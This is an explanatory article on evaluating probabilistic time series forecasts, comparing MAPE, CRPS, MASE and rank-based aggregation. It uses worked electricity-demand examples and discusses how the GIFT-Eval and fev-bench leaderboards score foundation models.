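# Comparing Probabilistic Forecasters with MAPE, CRPS and Rank-Based Summaries

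## From a single forecast to a leaderboard score

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity use. A forecasting model predicts how the series will continue. To compare models, an evaluator has each one forecast a period whose true values are already recorded, measures the errors, and combines them into a score for each model.

A leaderboard can condense forecasts into a score in several ways. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses the error of a single predicted number as a share of the actual value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a forecast's probabilities fitted what happened. Rank-based summaries use only the order in which the models finished on each dataset, not the size of their errors. These measures can put different models first on the same set of forecasts.

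The choice of measure matters more than it used to because of time series foundation models. Developers train these neural networks once on a very large collection of series, then apply them to new series without further training. This is called zero-shot forecasting. Developers present the models with tables of benchmark scores, where the top entries often differ by only about one percent, so changing the measure can change the winner.

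### A day of electricity demand

Suppose a grid operator records a city's electricity demand every hour, in megawatts (MW), and at the end of Monday wants a forecast for each hour of Tuesday. The forecast origin is the time of Monday's last reading, the last moment whose data the model may use. The horizon is the number of future steps to predict, here 24 (many papers call this the "prediction length"). Each prediction also has a lead time, the number of steps from the origin to the hour being predicted. The lead time is 1 for the first hour of Tuesday and 18 for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. Writers often use "horizon" for both, but the distinction is useful because a task with a horizon of 24 includes an easy prediction at lead time 1 and, usually, harder ones towards the end of the day.

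A model might predict that electricity demand from 5 to 6 p.m. will be 540 MW. This is a point forecast, a single number for one future value. If demand turns out to be 560 MW, the absolute error is 20 MW. The operator can't tell from the point forecast alone how much spare capacity to keep ready, so the model also has to supply quantiles. A 10% quantile of 505 MW means the model puts a 10% probability on demand at or below 505 MW, and a 90% quantile of 590 MW means it puts a 10% probability on demand above 590 MW. The 50% quantile is the median, which is often used as the point forecast.

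A predictive distribution gives probabilities for all possible values, and a list of quantiles is a compact but somewhat coarse way to write one down. General benchmarks were slow to score such forecasts. *GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compares its new benchmark with four older ones, none of which covered probabilistic forecasting. It defines the forecasting task as predicting a single distribution over the entire future period, which would include, for example, the chance that demand stays high all evening. The benchmarks score separate quantiles for each hour, which don't contain that chance.

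A forecast also needs something to beat. The usual opponent is the seasonal naive, a baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier. For hourly data with a daily season, its forecast at lead time $h$ is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-24}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, 24,$$

where $T$ is the forecast origin. Tuesday simply copies Monday. If Monday's demand between 5 and 6 p.m. was 520 MW, the seasonal naive misses by 40 MW where the model missed by 20.

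A model's score on one Tuesday is weak evidence of its accuracy, since that day might have been a holiday or the first hot day of the year. Rolling evaluation addresses this by moving the forecast origin forward repeatedly. The evaluator gives the model Tuesday's actual values, has it forecast Wednesday, and so on. A year of hourly data has 8,760 values, so reserving the final tenth for testing provides 876 hours, enough for 36 full, non-overlapping days.

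### From errors to a position in a table

Now suppose the operator splits the city into 50 districts, each with its own series, and the evaluator uses ten origins. Each model then makes 50 × 10 × 24 = 12,000 predictions, each with an error. Four operations turn those errors into a leaderboard position, and the evaluator must make a decision at each one.

The evaluator first chooses how to score a single step. For a point forecast, the score might be the error in megawatts or as a percentage; for quantiles, it is a penalty that treats forecasts above and below the actual value differently. This choice determines which number a model should give when it is unsure, so a model built for one score can look poor on another.

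The evaluator then averages over lead times, series and origins to get one error for the whole task. A plain average gives lead time 1 the same weight as lead time 24. If the score involves a division, the evaluator must also choose whether to divide before or after averaging. Suppose a large district used 1,000 MW and the forecast missed by 100, while a tiny one used 10 MW and the forecast missed by 5. The average of the two percentage errors is 30%, but the total miss divided by the total demand is 105/1,010, or about 10%. Dividing first gives both districts equal weight, whereas dividing last weights them by demand, so the tiny one barely affects the result.

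A benchmark contains many tasks, where a task is one dataset at one sampling frequency with one horizon. Their errors come in different units and sizes, as in this invented example with two models:

| Task | Seasonal naive error | Model A error | Model B error | A ÷ naive | B ÷ naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand (MW) | 40 | 30 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Shop sales (items) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
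| Website traffic (visits) | 200 | 180 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Averaging the raw errors gives 71.5 for model A and 52.2 for model B, but these averages mix megawatts, items and visits, and most of each comes from the website errors. So evaluators divide each model's error by a baseline's error on the same task. The last two columns show this relative error, and a value below 1 means the model beats the baseline. Evaluators also have to choose the baseline, which is usually the seasonal naive forecast.

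The last step is to combine the tasks. One option is to average the relative errors, usually with a geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the product of the three ratios. Model A gets 0.847 and model B gets 0.762, so B wins comfortably. Some benchmarks subtract this average from one and call the result a skill score, here 15.3% for A and 23.8% for B. The other option is to rank the competitors on each task, including the seasonal naive, and average the ranks. Model A finishes first, first and second, for an average rank of 1.33, while B finishes second, second and first, for 1.67. A now wins, although the forecasts and their errors are unchanged. Which model is better depends on what one wants from a forecaster, since A is slightly better on two tasks and B is much better on the third.

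### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Two public benchmarks supply most of the scores that developers of foundation models now quote. Salesforce AI Research released GIFT-Eval in October 2024. It covers about 144,000 series from seven domains, sampled at intervals from ten seconds to a year, and arranges them into 97 tasks. Counts of its datasets vary. Aksu and colleagues give 23, while *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) lists 55 in its table of rival benchmarks, apparently because it counts the same data at two frequencies as two datasets. The number of tasks matters more than the number of datasets because the benchmark averages over tasks.

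GIFT-Eval weights every task equally, even though the tasks differ greatly in size. The 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition form a single task. A set of just 22 series with ten-second readings counts at least three times in the average, because the benchmark includes short, medium and long forecasts of the same data. A model that suits those 22 series therefore gains more from them than from all the monthly M4 data.

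The 2024 paper reported MAPE, CRPS and Rank for each of 17 forecasting methods. Rank is a method's position by CRPS on each task, averaged over the tasks. The paper's tables are useful as worked examples because they show a point error, a probabilistic score and a rank side by side. They no longer show the state of the art, since they predate every model now near the top.

The public leaderboard dropped MAPE almost at once. The code history of Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard has an entry from about November 2024 labelled "change to MASE and geometric mean to aggregate results". MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the absolute error by the seasonal naive forecast's average past error on the same series. The changed file, *GIFT-Eval / src /utils.py*, also divides each model's scores by those of the seasonal naive. The leaderboard still ranked models only by CRPS for a while.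 According to the update log in Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* repository, the maintainers added a ranking by MASE on 5 August 2025, after requests from several groups, and let viewers sort by either.

The leaderboard now gives MASE and CRPS, both relative to the seasonal naive, and an average rank for each. The benchmark approximates CRPS with a weighted quantile loss (WQL) over nine quantiles, so the same column appears as CRPS on some pages and WQL on others.

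fev-bench appeared in 2025, from a team mostly at Amazon, and its authors revised it in 2026. It has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. In 46 of them the model also receives covariates, meaning other information that bears on the series, such as prices, promotions or weather. Shchur and colleagues deliberately avoided repeating a dataset at several horizons, on the grounds that such tasks are correlated and add little. They picked a horizon that a real user might want instead, for example 168 steps (a week) for hourly energy demand or 30 steps for daily retail sales. They score point forecasts with MASE and quantiles with scaled quantile loss (SQL), which uses the same scaling as MASE.

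Shchur and colleagues report two headline numbers, which correspond to the two ways of combining tasks in the example above. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the relative errors. The win rate is the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models that a model wins, counting a tie as half a win. They report both because the win rate ignores the size of the differences and changes whenever someone adds a model to the table. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, they substitute the seasonal naive forecast's error, which is a fairly mild penalty on a hard task and a severe one on an easy task.

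| Operation | GIFT-Eval leaderboard | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the origins | Non-overlapping windows in the final 10% of each dataset | 1 to 20 windows, fewer for datasets with many series |
| Score a step | Scaled absolute error (MASE); quantile loss at nine levels (CRPS or WQL) | Scaled absolute error (MASE); scaled quantile loss at nine levels (SQL) |
| Average within a task | All steps, series and windows together, skipping missing actual values | Over series and steps, then over windows |
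| Divide by a baseline | Seasonal naive | Seasonal naive |
| Combine the tasks | Geometric mean over 97 tasks; average rank | Geometric mean over 100 tasks, stated as a skill score; win rate |

Both benchmarks still use the seasonal naive as a unit of measurement, though every serious competitor now beats it easily. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) reports that the company's model had a lower error than the seasonal naive on all 100 fev-bench tasks. The baseline's scores still have to be correct, because mistakes in them can affect the rankings. When the GIFT-Eval maintainers corrected its scores and those of a simpler naive method in July 2025, two models near the bottom of the table each fell two places.

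### The models in front

The newest full comparison is in *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues, 15 October 2026). Mistral's Timestral-209M leads on GIFT-Eval, with a relative MASE of 0.6575 and a relative CRPS of 0.4460, and on fev-bench, with an SQL skill score of 50.39%. The smaller Timestral-123M is second on all three measures. The nearest model from another developer is The Forecasting Company's t0-gamma, with Google's TimesFM-3 close behind.

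A relative MASE of 0.6575 means the model's error is, on geometric average, about 34% below the seasonal naive's. The figure for t0-gamma is 0.6608, half a percent higher. Leads of this size don't last long. Google announced TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, and it topped both benchmarks in The Forecasting Company's comparison in mid-September. By mid-October, three models had passed it on both.

First place also depends on which models are included. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) counts 83 comparable entries on GIFT-Eval, all of them pretrained or zero-shot models, which leaves out systems that blend the forecasts of several models. One such blend, *RacineCast-1*, combines four public forecasters with fixed weights, and its makers report first place by both rankings when they added it to the GIFT-Eval table of 7 July 2026. The leaderboard can also be filtered by whether a model's training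 data overlapped with the test data and whether outsiders can rerun the evaluation. In April 2026 IBM Research announced that two of its models led under different filters: FlowState-r1.1 for point forecasts, among replicable zero-shot models without leaked test data, and PatchTST-FM-r1 for probabilistic forecasts, under a filter that excluded agentic systems but did not require models to be zero-shot.

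## Choosing a point error: what MAPE rewards

Suppose a shop is equally likely to sell 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 units of a product each day. Even a model that has learned this distribution perfectly must forecast a single number, and the best number depends on the error measure. Under squared error, it is the mean, 3.5. Under absolute error, any number from 3 to 4 is equally good because all of them are medians, while under MAPE the best forecast is 2.

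*Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (Kolassa and Martin, 2011) uses dice to warn companies against choosing a forecasting method, or rewarding accuracy, by MAPE. Kolassa's later commentary, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), discusses the general principle stated in its title. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that an evaluator should either announce the error measure before anyone forecasts or ask for a particular summary of the predictive distribution, such as its mean or a quantile. Otherwise the comparison partly tests who guessed the measure correctly.

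### The best forecast under each error

Write $Y$ for the unknown future value, $f$ for its probability density and $x$ for the point forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\,(Y-x)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (E\,Y - x)^2.$$

The forecaster can do nothing about the first part, and the second is zero when $x$ is the mean.

Raising a forecast by a tiny amount increases the absolute error by that amount for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above it. The expected absolute error therefore falls as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, and stops falling at the median.

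MAPE divides each miss by the actual value, so for a positive quantity the expected error is

$$E\,\frac{|Y-x|}{Y} = \int_0^\infty |y-x|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy.$$

This is an expected absolute error in which each outcome has an extra weight of $1/y$. To turn the weighted density back into a proper one, divide it by its total, $c = \int_0^\infty f(y)/y\,dy$, and call the result $g(y) = f(y)/(c\,y)$. The expected error becomes

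$$c \int_0^\infty |y-x|\,g(y)\,dy.$$

Since $c$ does not depend on the forecast, the best forecast minimises the expected absolute error under $g$, the distribution reweighted by $1/y$. This is the median of $g$, which Gneiting calls the (−1)-median. He proves more generally that if the error is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the best forecast is the same summary as without the weight, but taken from the reweighted distribution.

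With the die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. A roll of 1 has 41% of the weight, and rolls of 1 and 2 together have 61%, so the weighted median is 2. Forecasting 2 every day gives an expected MAPE of 52%, compared with 71% for forecasting the mean, 3.5. The die's distribution is symmetric, so MAPE can favour low forecasts even when the data isn't skewed, as long as the outcomes vary a lot relative to their size.

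### A skewed example

Skewed data widens the gap. Quantities such as sales are often modeled as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the value is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The median of a lognormal distribution is $e^{\mu}$, and its mean is higher, at $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, because occasional very large values raise it.

To find the forecast with the lowest MAPE, work with $z = \ln y$. The weight $1/y$ becomes $e^{-z}$, and multiplying the normal curve by it changes the exponent to

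$$-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - z \;=\; -\frac{\bigl(z-(\mu-\sigma^2)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

This is the same normal curve moved down by $\sigma^2$. The reweighted distribution is again lognormal, and its median is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$.

With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the three best forecasts are 0.37 for MAPE, 1 for absolute error and 1.65 for squared error. This table gives the expected error of each, and of a forecast of zero:

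| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| 0.37 (MAPE-best) | 68% | 1.32 | 6.31 |
| 1 (median) | 113% | 1.13 | 5.09 |
| 1.65 (mean) | 197% | 1.26 | 4.67 |

The MAPE column equals $1 - 2F(x) + c\,x\,(2G(x) - 1)$, where $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative probabilities under the original and the reweighted distribution. Here $F(x) = \Phi(\ln x)$, $G(x) = \Phi(\ln x + 1)$ and $c = e^{1/2}$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

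Each error measure ranks a different forecast first. On MAPE, the zero forecast beats every forecast above about 0.88, including the true median. A broken model that returns only zeros would therefore rank above a model that has the distribution exactly right and reports its median.

This matters because benchmarks usually score the median. Aksu and colleagues described the point metric of the original GIFT-Eval as "median" MAPE, apparently meaning the MAPE of each model's median forecast. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which scores models on data published after they make their forecasts, also uses the median forecast for MAPE. On both benchmarks, a model whose median is somewhat too low can score better than one whose median is right.

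An evaluator who has each model's quantiles could remove most of this handicap by using them to compute a point forecast suited to MAPE. One rough method is to weight each of the nine usual quantiles by one over its value and take the weighted median. In the lognormal example, this gives 0.59, with an expected MAPE of 76%, compared with 113% for the median. Nine quantiles are too coarse to recover the optimal forecast of 0.37.

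### How large the effect is

A standard deviation of 1 on the log scale means very noisy data, with about a third of the values either below 0.37 or above 2.7. Many series are much easier to predict. The next table keeps the median at 1 and changes only the spread:

| $\sigma$ | Mean | MAPE-best forecast | MAPE of the median | Lowest possible MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.990 | 8.01% | 7.97% |
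| 0.3 | 1.046 | 0.914 | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 1.649 | 0.368 | 112.6% | 68.3% |

For the lognormal, the median's MAPE is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the lowest possible value. At $\sigma = 0.1$, which might describe a city's electricity demand, this is a relative increase of half a percent. That difference is negligible for planning, but it could still decide a leaderboard contest as close as the one between Timestral-209M and t0-gamma.

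The choice of error measure may not change the overall order much when the methods differ clearly in quality. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study that compared methods by their average ranks, found only small discrepancies between the common measures. This finding is weaker evidence when the comparison is between a handful of neural networks with nearly equal scores, or when the series are very noisy.

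Larger disagreements do occur. On ten LiveHouse-TS datasets, the foundation model Toto-1.0 came last of twelve methods by root mean squared error (RMSE), but fifth by MAPE (average ranks 10.70 and 5.05). Part of the reason may be that Wen and colleagues use the mean forecast for RMSE and the median for MAPE, so a model with a good median and an erratic mean would rank better by MAPE.

### Values at and near zero

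When the actual value $y$ is positive and the forecast $x$ is not negative, a low forecast has a percentage error of $1 - x/y$, which can't exceed 100%. A high forecast has a percentage error of $x/y - 1$, which has no upper limit. For example, a forecast of 5 when the actual value is 1 has an error of 400%.

Forecasters don't know the actual value in advance, and MAPE gives them an incentive to be close to the low outcomes because the same miss produces a larger percentage error there. A forecast of 100 scores 100% if the outcome is 50, but only 33% if it is 150. The common description of MAPE as penalising high forecasts more than low ones is only partly right, because misses of the same size score equally for a given actual value. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 both score 50%.

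A few observations with actual values near zero can dominate MAPE. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and gave each day's true mean, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician's average percentage error was 258,000 times the actual value and the pessimist's was 14,000 times, so the pessimist won by a factor of 18. The pessimist also won narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, but only because the statistician gave means. Giving medians would have lowered the statistician's error to 0.86.

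No such correction exists for MAPE in this simulation. Prices close to zero are so common that $c$, the total of the weights, is infinite and the (−1)-median doesn't exist. Making any positive forecast smaller improves it. Gneiting's best entry was 0.0000000001, with a MAPE of 100%.

The percentage error is undefined when the actual value is zero, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for those cases. Suppose an item sells 10 units on one day in five, at random, and none on the others. Some forecasting software drops the days with zero sales, as Kolassa notes in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*. A forecast of 10 units every day then has a MAPE of 0%, although it predicts five times the item's total sales. Another evaluator might replace each zero in the denominator with a small number such as 0.001. The days with zero sales then get nearly all the weight, and the best forecast is zero. Someone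 reading a published MAPE often can't tell which rule the evaluator used.

Percentage errors also only make sense on a scale with a true zero. A forecast that misses by one degree when the actual temperature is 10 °C has an error of 10%. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast misses by 1.8 degrees out of 50, which is 3.6%.

### Symmetric MAPE, WAPE and MASE

The usual replacements for MAPE change what the evaluator divides by:

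| Measure | Absolute error divided by | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | The actual value | Median after reweighting by $1/y$ |
| Symmetric MAPE | The average of the actual value and the forecast | No simple general rule; the median for a lognormal |
| WAPE | The total of the actual values, after adding up the errors | Approximately the median |
| MASE | The seasonal naive forecast's average past error on the series | The median |

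Symmetric MAPE, one of the measures in the M3 forecasting competition of 2000, is symmetric in ratios. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 both score 67%. A forecast of 150 scores 40%, so when two errors are the same size, the measure penalises the low forecast more. Because of the symmetry in ratios, the best forecast for a lognormal is the median, which fixes one of MAPE's problems. The problem with zeros remains. If nothing sells, a forecast of 1 unit and a forecast of 1,000 both score 200%, the maximum. Some versions also leave out the absolute value signs in the denominator, so series with negative values can produce a negative "error".

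WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, divides the total absolute error by the total of the actual values, which gave 10% rather than 30% in the earlier example of two districts. Individual zeros among the actual values cause no problem, and on a fixed test set WAPE ranks models the same way as absolute error. However, large series dominate the result. Computing WAPE for each series and averaging the results avoids this, but it brings back some of MAPE's bias toward low forecasts, particularly over short horizons. When each series has only one predicted step, this averaged WAPE is identical to MAPE.

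Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE after testing the existing measures on three ordinary series: monthly returns on Disney shares, monthly sales of a lubricant, and a series from the M3 competition. Every other measure they tried gave infinite or undefined values somewhere. For one series with a horizon of $H$ steps, the version now common in benchmarks is

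$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} \frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|,$$

where $m$ is the length of the season, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. Hyndman and Koehler's own comparison on the M3 data used the change from one step to the next instead of a seasonal change.

Unlike MAPE's denominator, $a$ depends only on the past, so it can't give more weight to low outcomes, and the best forecast remains the median. Dividing by $a$ also makes series of different sizes count about equally, which WAPE does not do. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE fits the standard statistical tests for whether two forecasters are equally accurate, whereas various other measures do not.

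MASE also has problems with intermittent series, in which most values are zero. If an item sold a single unit once in the last 1,000 days, the average past error of the weekly seasonal naive forecast, $a$, is about 0.002, and missing the next sale by one unit gives a scaled error of about 500. If the item never sold, $a$ is zero and the scaled error is undefined. Shchur and colleagues checked that this doesn't happen in the fev-bench tasks, but an evaluator with a new dataset has to check it too.

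Absolute error causes another problem even when $a$ is a sensible size. The item that sells 10 units on one day in five has a median of zero. Forecasting zero every day gives an average absolute error of 2, while forecasting the mean, 2 units, gives 3.2. The MASE scores are about 0.63 and 1.00, so the useless forecast scores much better. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) makes the same point about absolute error, and Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, calls it "the intermittent demand trap". The mean has the lower average squared error, 16 against 20. For a shop deciding how many units to stock, a high quantile would be more useful than either forecast.

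Median forecasts also don't generally sum to the median of the total, which matters if a warehouse combines the forecasts of its stores. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two independent products with the same skewed demand, averaging 2 units each. The medians are 1.68 each, or 3.36 together, but the median of total demand is 3.67. The gap is much wider for the forecasts that minimize expected MAPE, which are 0.69 each, or 1.39 together, against 2.67 for the total. Only means add up in general, so squared error is the natural measure when forecasts have to be consistent across levels.

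### When MAPE is a reasonable choice

MAPE has stayed popular. In three surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used it, while no more than 10% used squared error. One reason is that it is easy to understand. If the forecast is 540 MW and demand is 560 MW, a manager immediately understands "3.6% off", but a MASE of 0.7 means little without an explanation of the baseline. MAPE also needs no past data, so it works for a new product whose history is too short to compute $a$.

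Sometimes a forecaster's actual loss is proportional to the percentage error. For example, a wind farm's contract might fine the owner a fixed sum for every percent by which the announced output misses the delivered output. The expected fine is then proportional to the expected MAPE, so the forecasts should be judged by MAPE rather than MASE, and the owner should announce the (−1)-median, however low it seems.

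For most other purposes, MAPE is defensible if the values stay well above zero and the uncertainty is small relative to their size. Wen and colleagues apply the first condition by reporting MAPE only when the target values stay away from zero. The second condition is easier to overlook. The die never shows less than 1, but its spread is large relative to its values, so a forecast of 2 still has a lower expected MAPE than the mean of 3.5.

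Machine-learning papers often ignore both conditions. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) report regularly finding papers that use MAPE as a generic error measure for time series, including where it is "clearly inadequate". In *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, Kolassa (2023) argues that changes in forecasting are making MAPE's known faults more serious. Retail is a likely example, since shops now want forecasts for each product, store and day, and many actual values at that level are zero.

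## Scoring the whole distribution: what CRPS rewards

Suppose a model forecasts the city's electricity demand from 5 to 6 p.m. as a normal distribution with a median of 540 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW, and demand turns out to be 560 MW. The median missed by 20 MW. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the whole forecast is 12.0 MW, where lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the score to Matheson and Winkler, who described it in 1976. The three common ways to calculate it all give the same number.

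### Three forms of the score

Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that demand is at most $x$, and let $y$ be the actual value. The usual definition is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For any threshold $x$, the forecast gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, "demand is at most $x$". The squared gap between that probability and what happened is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts of such events. The example forecast gave a 50% probability to demand of at most 540 MW, which didn't happen, so the penalty at that threshold is 0.25. CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds. Those below 560 MW contribute 11.9 MW and those above it 0.1 MW.

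The second form uses random draws from the forecast. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = E\,|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from a draw to the actual value, here 23.3 MW. The second is half the average distance between two draws, here 11.3 MW. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median. Subtracting it reduces the penalty for spread by exactly the amount needed to make the true distribution the best forecast.

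The third form uses quantiles. If $q_\tau$ is the predicted quantile at level $\tau$, its quantile loss is

$$L_\tau(y,q_\tau) = \begin{cases} 2\tau\,(y-q_\tau) & \text{if } y \ge q_\tau,\\ 2(1-\tau)\,(q_\tau-y) & \text{if } y < q_\tau, \end{cases}$$

and CRPS is the average loss over all levels, $\int_0^1 L_\tau(y,q_\tau)\,d\tau$. The example forecast has a 90% quantile of 565.6 MW, which was 5.6 MW too high and costs 2 × 0.1 × 5.6 = 1.1 MW. If demand had instead been 5.6 MW above this quantile, the cost would have been nine times as large.

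This asymmetry makes the true quantile the best answer, for the same reason that the median is best under absolute error. The expected increase and decrease in loss from raising $q_\tau$ slightly now balance when a share $\tau$ of the probability lies below it. The factor of 2 makes the loss at the median equal to the absolute error.

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a formula that needs no integration. With $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, it is

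$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the example $z = 1$, so the score is 20 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564) = 12.0 MW.

A point forecast is a distribution with all its probability on one number. Its CRPS is the absolute error. In the first form, a point forecast of 540 MW is completely wrong at every threshold between 540 and 560 MW and completely right everywhere else, so the total is 20 MW. This table keeps the median at 540 MW and changes only the standard deviation:

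| Standard deviation of the forecast (MW) | CRPS when demand is 560 MW |
|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 20.0 |
| 5 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 25.0 |

Some spread improves the score because the median was wrong, but a very wide forecast does worse than the bare point.

### Propriety, calibration and sharpness

In hindsight, the best forecast for any single outcome is a spike on the actual value, so a useful score has to reward good probabilities over many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report worsens their expected score.

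A sensible-looking score can fail this test. One of Gneiting and Raftery's examples adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the forecast's variance, so it seems to reward both accuracy and precision. But a forecaster can always improve this score by reporting a variance of zero, however uncertain the future is.

CRPS passes, and the proof resembles the one for squared error and the mean. If the true distribution function is $G$, the outcome is at most $x$ with probability $G(x)$, so the expected squared gap at $x$ splits into $G(x)(1-G(x))$ and $(F(x)-G(x))^2$. Adding up over all thresholds gives

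$$E\,\text{CRPS}(F,Y) = \int G(x)\,(1-G(x))\,dx + \int (F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx.$$

No forecaster can reduce the first integral, and the second is zero only if the forecast equals the true distribution. The argument holds only for distributions with a finite mean.

The next table gives the expected CRPS of four forecasts when the outcome is standard normal:

| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.564 |
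| Right median, half the true standard deviation | 0.610 |
| Right median, twice the true standard deviation | 0.656 |
| Point mass at the true median | 0.798 |

All four have the same median, so MASE would rank them equal. Under CRPS the true distribution scores 29% lower than the bare median.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. For example, 90% intervals should contain the actual value about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes.

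Their simulation shows why checking interval coverage is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and forecast that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes. A third forecaster knew the state but made one of three errors at random: centring the forecast half a unit too high, centring it half a unit too low, or using a standard deviation of 1.3.

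| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Random errors | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage is nearly the same for all three forecasters, while CRPS ranks them correctly. The climatological forecaster's theoretical CRPS is 0.798, the same as that of a point mass at the true median in the earlier table. In this setting, a forecast with the exact centre but no uncertainty scores the same as one with the correct long-run uncertainty but no information about today.

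### What benchmarks compute under the name CRPS

Foundation models often output a list of quantiles, so benchmarks replace the integral over all levels with an average over nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. For the demand forecast, the calculation looks like this:

| Level | Predicted quantile (MW) | Quantile loss at 560 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 514.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 523.2 | 14.7 |
| 0.3 | 529.5 | 18.3 |
| 0.4 | 534.9 | 20.1 |
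| 0.5 | 540.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.6 | 545.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.7 | 550.5 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 556.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 565.6 | 1.1 |
| Average | | 13.3 |

The exact CRPS is 12.0 MW. The nine-level version is usually higher because it leaves out the outermost levels, where the expected loss is smallest. A perfect standard normal forecast has an expected score of 0.617 with nine levels instead of the exact 0.564, while a point mass at the median scores 0.798 either way, so the perfect forecast's advantage shrinks from 29% to 23%.

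The score depends on which quantile levels are averaged. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams, asked for 23 quantiles between 0.01 and 0.99, spaced more closely in the tails. A plain average over those levels gives the perfect forecast a score of 0.503. Scores labelled CRPS are comparable only if the evaluators used the same levels.

The nine-level score is still proper for the nine quantiles, since each true quantile minimises its own expected loss. However, it can't distinguish two forecasts that agree on those quantiles and differ beyond them. One model might put the 99% quantile of demand at 590 MW and another at 2,000 MW, and their scores wouldn't change. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon foundation model that also outputs the 1% and 99% quantiles, to cover rare events better. GIFT-Eval and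 fev-bench don't test the accuracy of those two quantiles.

### Weighting large and small series

Quantile loss is in the units of the data, so a benchmark has to scale it before combining tasks. *TIMERSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to do this while testing an automated forecasting system on fev-bench and on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks. Weighted quantile loss (WQL), which TIME reports as CRPS, divides by the size of the actual values. Scaled quantile loss (SQL), the main probabilistic measure on fev-bench, divides by the seasonal naive forecast's average past error, as MASE does.

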